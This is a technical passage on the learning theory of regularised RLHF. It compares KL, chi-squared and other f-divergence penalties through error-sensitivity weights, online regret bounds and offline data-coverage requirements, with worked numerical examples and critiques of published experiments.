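The same argument works for penalties other than KL, and without a reward function. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study preferences that can be cyclic, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can represent such preferences, so the learner looks for a policy that no opponent can beat in a penalised game. They prove that the learned policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the squared estimation error for any penalty that is strongly convex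 in the ℓ1 norm. Without strong convexity, their argument gives only a linear bound.

### Which errors matter most

The size of the loss also depends on which reward is wrong. The optimality condition from the previous section is f′(x) = η(r(a) − λ). Suppose each estimated reward differs from the true one by a small error e(a). The slope f′ must change by η(e(a) − dλ), where dλ is the resulting change in λ, and dividing by f″(x) gives the change in the ratio x. Multiplying by π0(a) turns that into a change in probability:

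change in π(a) ≈ η w(a) (e(a) − ē), where w(a) = π0(a)/f″(x)

The changes have to sum to zero, so ē must be the average of the errors weighted by w. The loss is half the sum of each error times the change it causes, which simplifies to

loss ≈ (η/2) Σ w(a) (e(a) − ē)²

Wu and colleagues obtain the same expression in another form. They show that, at the true rewards, the second derivative of J is −η times a weighted covariance, with weights proportional to w. They say earlier theorists considered the error in the reward but not how strongly the policy reacts to it, and they use the strength of that reaction to decide which answers a learner should try.

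Labbi and colleagues note that the weights under KL are the policy's probabilities. The other rows of this table were calculated from the published formulas.

| Penalty | 1/f″(x) | Weight w(a) |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | 1 | π0(a) |
| Mixed χ² | x/(1 + x) | π0(a)π(a)/(π0(a) + π(a)) |
| Reverse KL | x | π(a) |
| Jensen–Shannon | x(1 + x) | π(a) + π(a)²/π0(a) |
| Forward KL | x² | π(a)²/π0(a) |

The weights differ most for an action that was rare under the reference and has become common. If its probability has risen from 1% to 20%, the weight on an error in its reward is 0.01 under χ², 0.2 under KL and 4 under forward KL. Under the mixed penalty, the weight is always smaller than both π0(a) and π(a). If an action's probability has fallen to zero under χ², its weight is also zero, because a small error in its reward leaves the probability at zero.

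### The three-action example with an error

In the three-action example, the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and η = 2. Suppose the learner estimates the reward of C as 1.1 instead of 1.

The average estimated reward under π0 rises from 0.25 to 0.26. With the χ² penalty, the ratios therefore become 0.48, 1.48 and 2.68, and the policy moves from (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) to (0.288, 0.444, 0.268). The new policy has a true expected reward of 0.490 and a penalty term of 0.1284, which gives J = 0.3616. The best policy has J = 0.3625, so the loss is 0.0009.

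Here are the exact losses for an error in C of either sign, and for errors half as large.

| Error in C's reward | χ² | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 0.00090 | 0.00234 | 0.00255 |
| −0.10 | 0.00090 | 0.00215 | 0.00322 |
| +0.05 | 0.00023 | 0.00057 | 0.00068 |
| −0.05 | 0.00023 | 0.00055 | 0.00076 |

Halving the error divides the loss by exactly four under χ², because its conjugate is quadratic as long as no action's probability falls to zero. For the two forms of KL, the factor is between 3.7 and 4.3 because higher-order terms also affect the loss. The approximate formula does not depend on the sign of the error, and it gives losses of 0.0009, 0.0023 and 0.0029 for an error of 0.1.

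The forward KL loss is only modestly larger than the KL loss, although forward KL gives C a weight of 2.3 and KL gives it 0.34. The gap is small because of the term ē. Forward KL gives C 88% of the total weight, so an error in C is close to a constant added to every reward, and such a constant does not affect the policy.

The ranking of the penalties depends on which action has the wrong reward. The next table uses the approximate formula, with an error of 0.1 in one reward at a time.

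| Action with the error | χ² | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0024 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 |
| B | 0.0021 | 0.0024 | 0.0019 |
| C | 0.0009 | 0.0023 | 0.0029 |

An error in the estimate for A, the most common action under the reference, causes twice as much regret under χ² as under forward KL. χ² reduces regret only for errors on rare actions, which usually have the worst estimates when the data come from the reference policy.

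Part of the difference also comes from the strength of the penalty. When η is tuned separately for each penalty so that all three policies have an expected reward of 0.53, as in the previous section, an error of 0.1 in C causes a loss of about 0.0011 under χ², 0.0023 under KL and 0.0027 under forward KL. The order is unchanged, but the gap between χ² and KL narrows from a factor of 2.5 to 2.

These losses are all in J, and plain reward responds differently to estimation errors. Overestimating C raises the true expected reward under χ² from 0.475 to 0.490, because the learner takes the best action more often than the penalised optimum does. Underestimating C by 0.1 lowers the reward to 0.460, and underestimating it by 0.05 lowers it to 0.4675, so halving the error only halves the change in reward. A small change in the policy has no first-order effect on J at J's maximum, but it does have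 one on reward, because the penalty keeps reward below its own maximum.

### Strong convexity of f and of the divergence

As noted in the opening section, KL is strongly convex as a function of the policy even though x log x is not. This difference affects how much a learner needs to know about rare actions.

Suppose that each probability π(a) changes by a small amount v(a). The curvature of an f-divergence in that direction is

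Σ v(a)² f″(x)/π0(a)

When the policy changes in direction v, the penalty's second derivative is Σ v(a)²/π0(a) for χ² and Σ v(a)²/π(a) for KL. Both sums divide by probabilities that sum to one, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality both are at least (Σ |v(a)|)², the squared ℓ1 length of the change. Both penalties are therefore 1-strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm. KL stays curved even when the ratio x = π(a)/π0(a) is large and the second derivative of x log x, which is 1/x, is close to zero. A large ratio requires a small π0(a), and dividing 1/x by π0(a) gives 1/π(a), which is never below 1.

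Forward KL has a curvature of Σ v(a)² π0(a)/π(a)², and the same inequality guarantees only a constant equal to the smallest reference probability. The true constant can be almost that small. Suppose that two answers each have a reference probability of one in a million, and that the policy divides nearly all its probability equally between them. For a shift of probability from one to the other, the curvature is about two millionths of the squared ℓ1 length, whereas under KL it is about equal to the squared ℓ1 length. The three-action example shows a milder failure. With a constant of 1, an error of 0.1 in one reward could cause a loss of at most 0.0025, but under forward KL the loss is larger than that for errors of either sign.

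A guarantee in the ℓ1 norm has a practical weakness, because it bounds the loss by the largest error in any action's reward. No dataset can keep that error small for every possible response of a language model. Strong convexity of f gives a more useful bound. If f″ is at least α everywhere, Zhao and colleagues show that the loss is at most

(η/α) × (average squared error under π0)

Fitting rewards by least squares to data from the reference policy reduces this average, and a rare response contributes little to it. For KL, the corresponding bound is η times the average squared error under the policy that is optimal for some blend of the true and estimated rewards. That policy may favour responses that hardly appear in the data, so the data's coverage matters more for KL.

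The choice of norm also matters outside reinforcement learning. Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, use divergences to bound how much worse a trained model performs on new data than on its training data. They note that χ² meets the condition for strong convexity with equality if the norm weights each squared change by 1/π0(a). They also consider a family of squared distances, with a parameter p between 1 and 2, that includes χ² at p = 2. The strong convexity constant shrinks as p falls and reaches zero at p = 1, where the distance becomes squared total variation.

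Total variation remains flat in some directions even when squared. If A and B both stay below their reference probabilities, moving probability from one to the other changes neither total variation nor its square.

In the three-action example with a total variation penalty, the best policy at η = 1.9 is (0, 0.3, 0.7). B keeps its probability because its reward is 0.5 below C's, and the gap must exceed 1/η, or about 0.526, before that probability moves to C. If the learner overestimates C's reward by 0.1, the estimated gap rises to 0.6 and all of B's probability moves to C, causing a loss of 0.0079. An error of 0.05 also crosses the threshold and causes the same loss, while an error of 0.02 causes none. Across different values of η, the worst loss from overestimating C's reward by a small amount e is about 0.6e. It occurs when 1/η is just below 1 + e, so that the error moves all of A's probability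 to C. The worst loss therefore shrinks only in proportion to the error, as it does without a penalty.

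## How does regret grow under each penalty when the learner gathers its own data?

The previous section treated the errors in the estimated rewards as fixed. When a learner gathers its own data, its policy also determines which actions it observes, and therefore which errors it can correct.

After n observations, the loss in a round falls like 1/n under a curved penalty, but it can fall as slowly as 1/√n without one. Summed over n from 1 to a million, 1/n gives about 14 and 1/√n gives about 2,000. Regularised regret can therefore grow like log T, while regret without a penalty grows like √T. The learner gets the smaller total only if it keeps observing the actions whose errors matter.

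### Optimism under a KL penalty

In their work on online learning, Zhao and colleagues proved the first logarithmic regret bound for KL-regularised contextual bandits that makes no assumption about how well the data cover the actions. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, uses optimism, which means that it overestimates the rewards of actions the learner has rarely tried. Ji and colleagues give a simple version for K actions and no context. In each round, the learner does the following:

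1. It counts how often it has tried each action and averages the rewards it received.
2. It adds a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ)/n) to each average, where n is the number of tries and δ sets the acceptable chance of failure. It caps the result at 1.
3. It computes the best policy for these inflated rewards by multiplying each reference probability by e^(η × inflated reward) and rescaling.
4. It draws an action from that policy and observes the reward.

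With four actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the bonus is 0.60 after 100 tries and 0.06 after 10,000. With high probability, the inflated rewards never fall below the true ones.

Overestimating helps because the KL bound from the previous section averages the squared error under a policy that is optimal for some blend of the true and estimated rewards. If the learner underestimates a good action, this policy may take it much more often than the learner does, so the error matters but the learner gathers little data to correct it. Zhao and colleagues show that if the learner overestimates every reward, the bound can instead average the squared error under the learner's current policy, which is also the policy that gathers the data.

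The squared bonus is proportional to (log T)/n, and adding up 1/n for each action gives another factor of about log T. Total regret is therefore at most of order ηK(log T)².

A learner cannot count tries separately for every possible response to every prompt. The general version of KL-UCB therefore assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known set of N candidates. The bonus for a response depends on how much two candidates can differ on it, relative to how much they differ on past data. Regret is at most of order η × d × log(NT), where d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new observations can still be surprising given the past data. For K unrelated actions, Ji and colleagues calculate that this general bound becomes ηK²(log T)², which is K times larger than their own.

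Zhao and colleagues also extend the result to sequential problems with H steps, where the bound gains a factor of H². If each token is a step, that factor is a million for a 1,000-token response, so the bound is of little use for token-level training.

They suggest their theory may explain why language models need so little data during fine-tuning. Their examples are a Claude model with 52 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion, which improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. This is weak support, because both models' extensive pre-training could explain the fast improvement without the penalty.

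### Why the rate returns to √T as the penalty weakens

Ji and colleagues proved upper bounds for KL-UCB and lower bounds for any algorithm. This table leaves out constants and, in the upper bounds, logarithms of K and 1/δ.

| Penalty strength | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK(log T)² | ηK log(T/(η²K)) |
| η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT)/log K |

The growth of regret changes where ηK equals √(KT). After T rounds, a learner has about T/K observations per action, so it cannot reliably detect reward differences smaller than about Δ = √(K/T). If ηΔ is small, the best penalised policy hardly depends on which action is better, and in the hardest problems a mistake costs about ηΔ² per round. If ηΔ is large, the best policy almost always takes the better action, and a mistake costs about Δ per round. Over T rounds, these losses add up to about ηK in the first case and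 √(KT) in the second.

Proving the lower bound for strong penalties required a new set of hard problems. In the standard construction, one unknown action may be better than the rest. Under a strong penalty and a uniform reference, any good policy gives that action only about 1/K of the probability, so overlooking it adds only ηΔ²/K to the regret, and the resulting bound lacks the factor of K. Ji and colleagues instead give half the actions rewards slightly above or below ½, so the learner has to determine which is the case for each of those K/2 actions.

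The logarithm comes from adding up the regret from each round. At round t, the learner still cannot detect reward differences of about √(K/t). Missing them adds about ηK/t to the regret in that round, and the sum of 1/t grows like log T. The hardest size of difference changes from round to round, so Ji and colleagues draw the rewards from a continuous range to get one set of problems that stays hard throughout.

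For a fixed η, the upper bounds suggest that regret starts to grow more slowly after about η²K rounds. Ji and colleagues simulated four actions with a uniform reference and rewards of Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0, running a million rounds for many values of Δ. They did this without a penalty and with η = 5, 20, 100 and 500, for which η²K is 100, 1,600, 40,000 and 1,000,000. For each η, they recorded the largest regret over all values of Δ. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed over time, and more so for smaller η, as the theory predicts.

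The guarantee is weaker than the threshold suggests. The √(KT log T) bound holds at any η, because an optimistic learner's loss in a round is at most its average overestimate. In the simulated problem, ignoring constants, the ηK(log T)² bound is smaller only when η is below about 10, far below the nominal threshold of 500.

The threshold also limits what the fast rate implies about true reward. In the opening section, η had to grow like √T for low regularised regret to guarantee true-reward regret of order √T. At that penalty strength, regularised regret grows like √T, so the logarithmic rate no longer holds.

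### Other f-divergences and the constant C

Wu and colleagues extended the optimistic approach to other f-divergences and to human comparisons. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in reward. In each round, the learner draws one answer from its current policy and one from its previous policy, and a person picks the better one. The learner fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far, adds a bonus, and computes the best policy for the total. Because comparisons give information only about differences in reward, the bonus depends on how much the reward difference between two answers can vary across the candidate reward functions.

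The regret is at most of order

η × C × d × log(NT/δ)

where N and d have the same meaning as before, with d now defined for pairs of answers. The penalty affects this bound through C, which Wu and colleagues define using h, the inverse of f′. C is the largest value of h′/h over all answers and all blends of the candidate reward functions. At the slope f′(x), h returns x, and its derivative there is 1/f″(x). Therefore

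C = largest value of 1/(x f″(x))

In the previous section, each error had a weight of w(a) = π0(a)/f″(x). The policy takes action a with probability π0(a)x, and dividing the weight by this probability also gives 1/(x f″(x)). C therefore measures how much an error can matter relative to how often the learner observes the action.

| Penalty | 1/(x f″(x)) | C |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed χ² | 1/(1 + x) | Below 1, depends on the smallest ratio |
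| Reverse KL plus forward KL | x/(1 + x) | Below 1, depends on the largest ratio |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | x | The largest ratio |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 + x | The largest ratio plus 1 |
| χ² | 1/x | No finite limit as x approaches 0 |

Wu and colleagues analyse the first four penalties, and the last two rows follow from the same formula. Their scaling of the χ² term changes the entry for the mixed penalty to 1/(1 + 2x), which still keeps C below 1.

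The advantage of the mixed penalty can be very small, because C depends on the worst case and 1/(1 + x) approaches 1 when any action's ratio x approaches zero. In the three-action example from the earlier sections, the ratio for action A is about 0.12 at η = 8, so C is at least 0.89, compared with 1 for KL. Forward KL has a much larger disadvantage, with a constant of at least 8.5 in the same example. In general, its constant can approach 1/π0(a) for a rare action that becomes common.

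Pure χ² falls outside the theorem because its slope is finite at x = 0. In the formula, an error under χ² matters in proportion to π0(a) even when the learner almost never takes the action, so data from the learner's own policy may not correct it. This makes the proof difficult, but it doesn't show that χ² learns slowly.

### A smaller constant can come with a lower reward

Each of these bounds compares the learner with the best policy for its own penalised objective. A smaller C gives a better guarantee of approaching that policy, but the policy may earn less reward. In the three-action example at η = 2, the smaller a penalty's C, the less reward its best policy earns.

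| Penalty | Largest 1/(x f″(x)) at the true rewards | Expected reward of the best penalised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed χ² | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.53 |
| Forward KL | 4.8 | 0.60 |

A learner with the mixed penalty could have zero regularised regret and still receive less reward than a forward KL learner that is well short of its own target. Changing η would change both columns, so the table does not show that forward KL is the better choice either.

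### Sampling where the policy is most sensitive

An optimistic learner has to compute a bonus in every round, which can be a hard optimisation problem. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm with no bonus. It draws answers in proportion to the weights w(a), so it gathers the most data where a small error in the reward would change the policy the most.

Early estimates can be so wrong that an important answer gets almost no weight. To guard against this, the learner draws both answers from the weighted distribution in only some rounds. In the others, it multiplies the weights by e^(estimated reward) to draw one answer and by e^(−estimated reward) to draw the other, so it compares an answer that looks good with one that looks bad. It then refits the rewards, giving some prompts more influence than others, and updates the policy.

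After T comparisons, the shortfall of the learned policy is at most of order p/T with high probability, where p is the number of parameters in the reward function. The rate comes from matching the data to the objective, because this way of sampling gives the most precise estimates in the directions where J curves most sharply, which is where errors increase the shortfall most.

The result holds in the limit of large T and doesn't establish how many comparisons are enough. It also applies only to the learned policy. During training, people see answers from the sampling distributions, which may score worse on J. A 1/T gap for the final policy therefore doesn't guarantee logarithmic regret for the answers people saw during training.

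Wu and colleagues compared both algorithms with uniform sampling and with greedy sampling, which uses the estimated rewards without a bonus. They used a small simulated problem with 10 fixed actions, random contexts and a reward function with 25 parameters, and repeated each run five times. The algorithm based on the weights did best. Greedy sampling was competitive, which they attribute to the randomness that the penalty leaves in the policy. Both of their algorithms had smaller shortfalls with the mixed penalty, and with the sum of reverse and forward KL, than with KL alone.

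They take this last result as support for their theory about C, but much of the difference could come from differences in the strength of the penalties. At x = 1, the second derivative of f is 3 for their mixed penalty, 2 for the sum of the two KL terms and 1 for KL. When the policy is near the reference, the same error in the rewards therefore causes a third as much loss under the mixed penalty as under KL at the same η, and half as much under the sum. They describe no adjustment of η to compensate.

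Wu and colleagues' analysis gives an upper bound on the gap that falls as 1/T under both forward and reverse KL. They report that Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, had proved a 1/T rate for reverse KL but only 1/√T for forward KL. The two results are compatible because both are upper bounds, and the constant in the 1/T bound can be very large under forward KL. If that constant is 1,000 and the other factors are equal, the 1/T bound is tighter only after a million comparisons.

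### Cyclic preferences and strongly convex penalties

The results so far assume that every answer has a reward. Lee and colleagues, in their work on bilinear preferences, drop this assumption. They describe each answer by a vector φ of d known features and model the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

μ(φ1ᵀ Θ φ2)

where μ is an increasing function such as the logistic function, and Θ is an unknown matrix. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of φ1ᵀ Θ φ2, so the two probabilities always sum to one.

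For example, suppose three answers, A, B and C, sit at equal angles around a circle, so that each has two features, and Θ rotates vectors by a quarter turn. With a logistic μ, people then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each about 70% of the time. As before, the learner looks for a policy that no opponent can beat. Its shortfall X in a round is ½ minus its penalised score against the strongest opponent.

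The proof that X is at most proportional to the squared estimation error has three steps. Let ε be the size of the error in the estimated Θ, and let D be the distance between the learned policy and its strongest opponent.

- In the estimated game, no opponent can beat the learned policy. An opponent can therefore beat it in the true game only because the two games differ. The penalties are identical in both games, so they cancel.
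- A policy that plays against a copy of itself scores exactly ½ in both games. The difference between the games therefore vanishes when the opponent copies the learned policy, and in general it is at most of order εD + ε².
- The opponent's penalised score is highest at the strongest opponent, and strong convexity makes it fall at least quadratically with distance from there. The learned policy, used as its own opponent, scores ½. The strongest opponent's advantage is therefore at least of order D²/η, which means that D is at most of order √(ηX).

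Putting these steps together and ignoring constants gives

X ≤ ε√(ηX) + ε²

Lee and colleagues call this inequality self-bounding because X appears on both sides. X is at most 4ηε² if the first term on the right is larger, and at most 2ε² if the second is larger.

Lee and colleagues apply this to greedy sampling. In each round, one answer comes from the unbeatable policy for the current estimate, and the other comes from a separate exploration policy. With a logistic μ, the regret is at most of order

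η d⁴ (log T)²/c or d² √T log T/√c

whichever is smaller. The number c measures how well the exploration policy covers the features. It is the smallest average squared size of the feature vectors in any one direction. The (log T)² bound applies for strong penalties, and the √T bound takes over as η grows, as in the KL bandit. Regret counts only the learned policy, so poor answers from the exploration policy do not add to it.

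This generality makes the first bound grow quickly with the number of features, d. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, c cannot exceed 1/d, and the bound is at least of order ηd⁵(log T)². With only 10 features, d⁵ is 100,000. The theorem also requires the sampled answers to cover every direction in the feature space. Lee and colleagues argue that practitioners already get varied data by sampling from several models or at several temperatures, but this doesn't ensure that coverage.

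The (log T)² bound holds for any strongly convex penalty, but it is inversely proportional to the penalty's strong convexity constant in the ℓ1 norm, which varies widely. The constant is 1 for both KL and the pure χ² penalty, so the result covers the pure χ² penalty that Wu and colleagues exclude. For the sparse Tsallis regulariser, the constant is one divided by the number of actions, and for forward KL it can be tiny, as the previous section showed. The bound for either of these would be practically useless for a language model with a huge number of possible responses.

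When there are many features, Lee and colleagues propose exploring for a fixed number of rounds, T₀, and then using one policy for the rest. Exploration adds about T₀ to the regret. If the squared error after exploration is about 1/T₀, the remaining rounds add about ηT/T₀. Setting T₀ to √(ηT) makes these two terms equal, so regret grows like √T. If the loss were proportional to the error rather than its square, the best T₀ would give regret of order T^(2/3), the usual rate for this kind of algorithm. Their bound replaces the explicit powers of d with the square root of the rank of Θ, but it contains a factor of 1/c², which is at least d².

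The earlier *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) needs no exploration policy, but its analysis applies only to the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL penalty keeps every probability ratio between e^(−η) and e^η, so any such policy gathers some data on every action that another might take. This coverage shrinks exponentially as η grows. Lee and colleagues give the resulting bound for general preferences as e^(9η)(log T)², where the exponential factor is about 8,100 at η = 1 and 3.5 × 10¹⁹ at η = 5. Ji and colleagues list a milder factor of ηe^(2η) for greedy sampling with preference data, but even this is about 110,000 at η = 5. Lee and colleagues' own bound grows only linearly in η until the √T bound takes over, but it requires an exploration policy that covers all the features.

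## How much must past data cover for each penalty?

In offline learning, a developer trains a policy on a fixed dataset, such as a set of prompts, answers and ratings, without collecting more. The learner cannot correct a mistaken estimate by trying the action again, so the result depends on which actions the dataset contains. Theorists usually assume that the reference policy π0 also generated the data.

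### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

Suppose π0 takes one common action, A, with probability 0.5 and each of 1,000 rare actions with probability 0.0005. The reward is 1 with probability 0.5 for A and 0.1 for each rare action, and is otherwise 0. At η = 20, the best policy takes A more than 99.9% of the time under either a KL or a χ² penalty.

**Single-policy concentrability**, C, is the largest ratio between an action's probability under the best penalised policy and its probability under π0. Here it is 2, because A goes from 50% to nearly 100%. **All-policy concentrability** is the largest such ratio for any candidate policy, which here is 2,000 because a policy could always take the same rare action. In a dataset of 2,000 observations, A appears about 1,000 times and each rare action about once, which is enough to evaluate the best policy but not most of the alternatives.

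Past data may not provide useful coverage even if every action has a positive probability. Latham and Moharrami assume that π0 can produce every response, but note that their guarantees can still be weak if the data hardly vary in some direction.

The ratio C also doesn't account for what can be learned about one action from data on another. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a different measure, D²(a), in their offline analysis. For any two candidate reward functions, we can divide their squared difference on action a by their average squared difference under π0, and D²(a) is the largest possible value of this ratio. The single-policy version averages D²(a) over the actions of the best policy, and the all-policy version takes the maximum over all actions. If the actions are unrelated, D²(a) is 1/π0(a), so the two versions are 2.7 and 2,000 in the example above.

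The two measures can differ greatly when actions share features. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three actions in which the third action's reward is always the sum of the other two rewards. The best policy takes the third action half the time. As that action becomes rarer in the data, C grows without limit, but the single-policy average of D² stays below 12 because the learner can work out the third reward from the other two.

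### Why a KL learner needs pessimism

Suppose a learner with a KL penalty averages the observed rewards of each action and computes the best policy for those averages. With 2,000 observations, about 39 of the rare actions will by luck have only successes, so their estimated reward will be 1. The KL formula multiplies their reference probabilities by e²⁰, compared with about e¹⁰ for A. The learned policy takes these actions 99.9% of the time, and its true expected reward is about 0.10 instead of 0.50.

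Pessimism prevents this by lowering the estimate for any action the data say little about. The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues propose, KL-PCB, has three steps:

1. It fits a reward function to the data by least squares.
2. It subtracts a margin from each estimate. The margin is proportional to the square root of D²(a) and shrinks like 1/√n, and it is large enough that the lowered estimates almost never exceed the true rewards.
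3. It multiplies each reference probability by e^(η × lowered estimate) and rescales.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler margin for S contexts and K unrelated actions. It subtracts √(4 log(2SK/δ)/m) from the estimate for an action with m observations in a context, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, A's estimate in the example falls by 0.21 to about 0.29. The estimate for an action with a single observation falls by 6.5, to −5.5 if that observation was a lucky success, so the policy takes A almost every time.

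Zhao and colleagues prove that KL-PCB comes within ε of the best penalised value with a number of samples of order

η × D² × log N/ε

where D² is the single-policy version and N is, roughly, the number of candidate reward functions. By their account, earlier analyses had reached 1/ε only with all-policy coverage, and only 1/ε² with single-policy coverage.

### How pessimism removes the intermediate policy

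The proof starts from the earlier KL bound, which averages the squared error under an intermediate policy. That policy is optimal for the blend

γ × (estimated reward) + (1 − γ) × (true reward)

for some unknown γ between 0 and 1. In the example with plain estimates, the average squared error is below 0.001 under the best policy (γ = 0), but about 0.81 under the learned one (γ = 1). Because γ is unknown, the earlier proof needed data that cover every policy the blend could produce.

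Now suppose that no estimate exceeds the true reward, and let Δ(a) be the estimate minus the truth, which is never positive. As γ rises, the blend lowers the rewards of the actions with the largest errors the most, so the intermediate policy moves away from those actions. The average of Δ² changes at the rate

η × (average of Δ³ − average of Δ² × average of Δ)

This is η times the covariance of Δ² and Δ. It cannot be positive, because Δ² is largest where Δ is most negative. The average squared error is therefore highest at γ = 0, where the intermediate policy is the best policy. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough to bound the error.

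Older proofs about pessimism don't reach the fast rate because their comparison of the two policies cancels the penalty terms. This leaves the average error instead of its square, and the average error shrinks only like 1/√n.

The covariance argument is specific to reverse KL. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that it fails for forward KL, but obtains a 1/ε rate with a different proof that uses pessimism.

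### The coverage factor is unavoidable under KL

Zhao and colleagues show that every algorithm needs this kind of coverage by constructing problems with two actions in each context. One action has a reference probability of 1/C and a reward slightly above or slightly below ½, and the learner has to find out which. The other action is common and has a lower reward, chosen so that the best policy takes each action about half the time.

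With C = 100 and η = 20, for example, the common action has a reward of about 0.27. The best policy takes the rare action half the time, but that action makes up only 1% of the data, so each useful observation of its reward takes 100 samples on average. The resulting lower bound on the number of samples is of order C × log N × min(η/ε, 1/ε²), which grows in proportion to the coverage term C whether the penalty is strong or weak.

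This lower bound uses C while the upper bound uses D², and these quantities can differ by a factor as large as the number of context–action pairs. Ji and colleagues close the gap for unrelated actions by showing that, ignoring logarithms, the best possible loss after n samples is of order ηSKC/n when η is below about √(n/(SKC)), and √(SKC/n) when η is above that threshold. In the 1,001-action example the threshold is about 1, so the theory guarantees almost nothing at η = 20, even though the pessimistic learner does well there.

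Under KL, plain estimates can also give a 1/n rate without pessimism, as they do for greedy sampling online, but the bound is again exponential in η. For offline preference data, Ji and colleagues list a bound of order ηe^η log N/n, in which the exponential factor is 485 million at η = 20.

### Strongly convex f removes the coverage factor

For a penalty with a strongly convex f, such as χ², Zhao and colleagues use no pessimism. The learner fits rewards by least squares and computes the best policy for those estimates. If f″ is at least α everywhere, the number of samples it needs is of order

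η × log N/(αε)

with no coverage factor. This follows from the earlier bound for such penalties, which averages the squared error under π0. Least squares reduces that average at a rate of order (log N)/n, so the proof never has to transfer the error to another policy.

They also prove a matching lower bound, using problems with a χ² penalty, two actions and a uniform reference policy. The η/(αε) requirement therefore remains even when the data cover both actions equally well.

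In the 1,001-action example, plain averages with a χ² penalty give a policy that takes A about 75% of the time, with a true expected reward of about 0.40. That is far better than the 0.10 from plain averages under KL, but worse than the 0.50 from pessimistic KL. The theorem allows this because, although it has no coverage factor, it still contains log N, which is of order 1,000 or more when the learner must estimate 1,001 unrelated rewards.

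### What the experiments tested

Zhao and colleagues also varied the reference policy in the two-armed bandits mentioned earlier, where the loss fell roughly as 1/n. The loss depended on coverage with the KL penalty but not with the χ² penalty. In another run, they reduced α in proportion to 1/n, and the loss stayed flat as n grew. This agrees with the prediction that the loss is proportional to 1/(αn).

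They then simulated a linear bandit with 100 actions and 20 features, using three reference policies to gather data. The first was uniform, so it gave the best action a probability of 1%. The second put 90% of its probability on the four worst actions and spread the rest over all 100, which gave the best action 0.1%. The third did the same with 95% on the 20 worst, which gave the best action 0.05%. A consistent gap separated the three loss curves under the KL penalty, but under χ² the curves nearly coincided once the sample was large.

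The last experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each image was a context and the ten labels were the actions. The reference was either uniform or spiked, with half its probability on the label 0 and the other half spread evenly over all ten labels. The two references gave different losses under KL with small samples, but the gap closed as the sample grew, and it closed sooner under χ².

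The MNIST result is weak evidence because the spiked reference only halves the probability of each label from 1 to 9, which hardly changes coverage. A fixed coverage factor would also leave a constant gap on the plots' logarithmic axes, as it did in the linear bandit, rather than a gap that closes. The result doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe worst cases.

All three experiments measured the loss in J. Changing the reference policy also changes J and the best policy under J, so a χ² learner with poor data can have a small loss because that policy has moved towards the poor actions.

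### Does χ² really need no coverage?

The penalised objective does not need a coverage condition, but coverage still affects the sample requirement through η. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues explain that the stronger penalty keeps the learned policy from moving far from π0. Under the χ² formula, with rewards between 0 and 1, no probability ratio in the best policy can exceed 1 + η, so making some action C times as likely as under π0 requires an η of at least C − 1. Because the sample requirement is proportional to η, it grows at least in proportion to C − 1.

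Suppose one of the 1,000 rare actions succeeds every time. This table gives the best penalised policies at η = 20 when all rewards are known.

| | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the excellent action | 96% | 0.6% |
| Expected reward | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Single-policy concentrability | About 1,900 | 12 |

The χ² learner needs little information about the excellent action because its target policy rarely takes that action. The learner can reach this target and still receive only about half of the available reward. If the action had a reference probability of zero, both penalties would exclude it.

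A short calculation gives a guarantee in true reward. Compare the learned policy with any policy whose probability ratios are at most C. The χ² penalty of that policy is at most (C − 1)/(2η), so

true-reward shortfall ≤ regularised shortfall + (C − 1)/(2η)

To bring the last term down to ε/2, η must be at least (C − 1)/ε. The number of samples needed to bring the regularised shortfall down to ε/2 is then of order C × log N/ε², which again includes the coverage factor and the slower 1/ε² rate.

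χ² still has a real advantage here, because this guarantee needs only single-policy coverage and no pessimism. If the comparison policy always takes A, then C = 2, and an η of 10 is enough for ε = 0.1. With plain estimates under KL, the corresponding bound can also contain the all-policy factor of 2,000. χ² preference optimisation, from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, relies on the same advantage.

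### An earlier guarantee for true reward

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, had already used strongly convex penalties for sequential problems. They penalise occupancy, the share of discounted time a policy spends on each state-action pair, instead of the action probabilities alone. Their algorithm, PRO-RL, jointly learns the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data's and the value of each state.

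They show why states matter with a small example. Both starting actions appear in the data, and both can lead to the maximum reward. However, one leads to a state that the data don't cover, where only one of two actions earns the reward. Without a penalty, their algorithm cannot distinguish between the starting actions, even with infinite data, and may choose the one that leads to the uncovered state. Penalising occupancy keeps the policy in states that the data cover.

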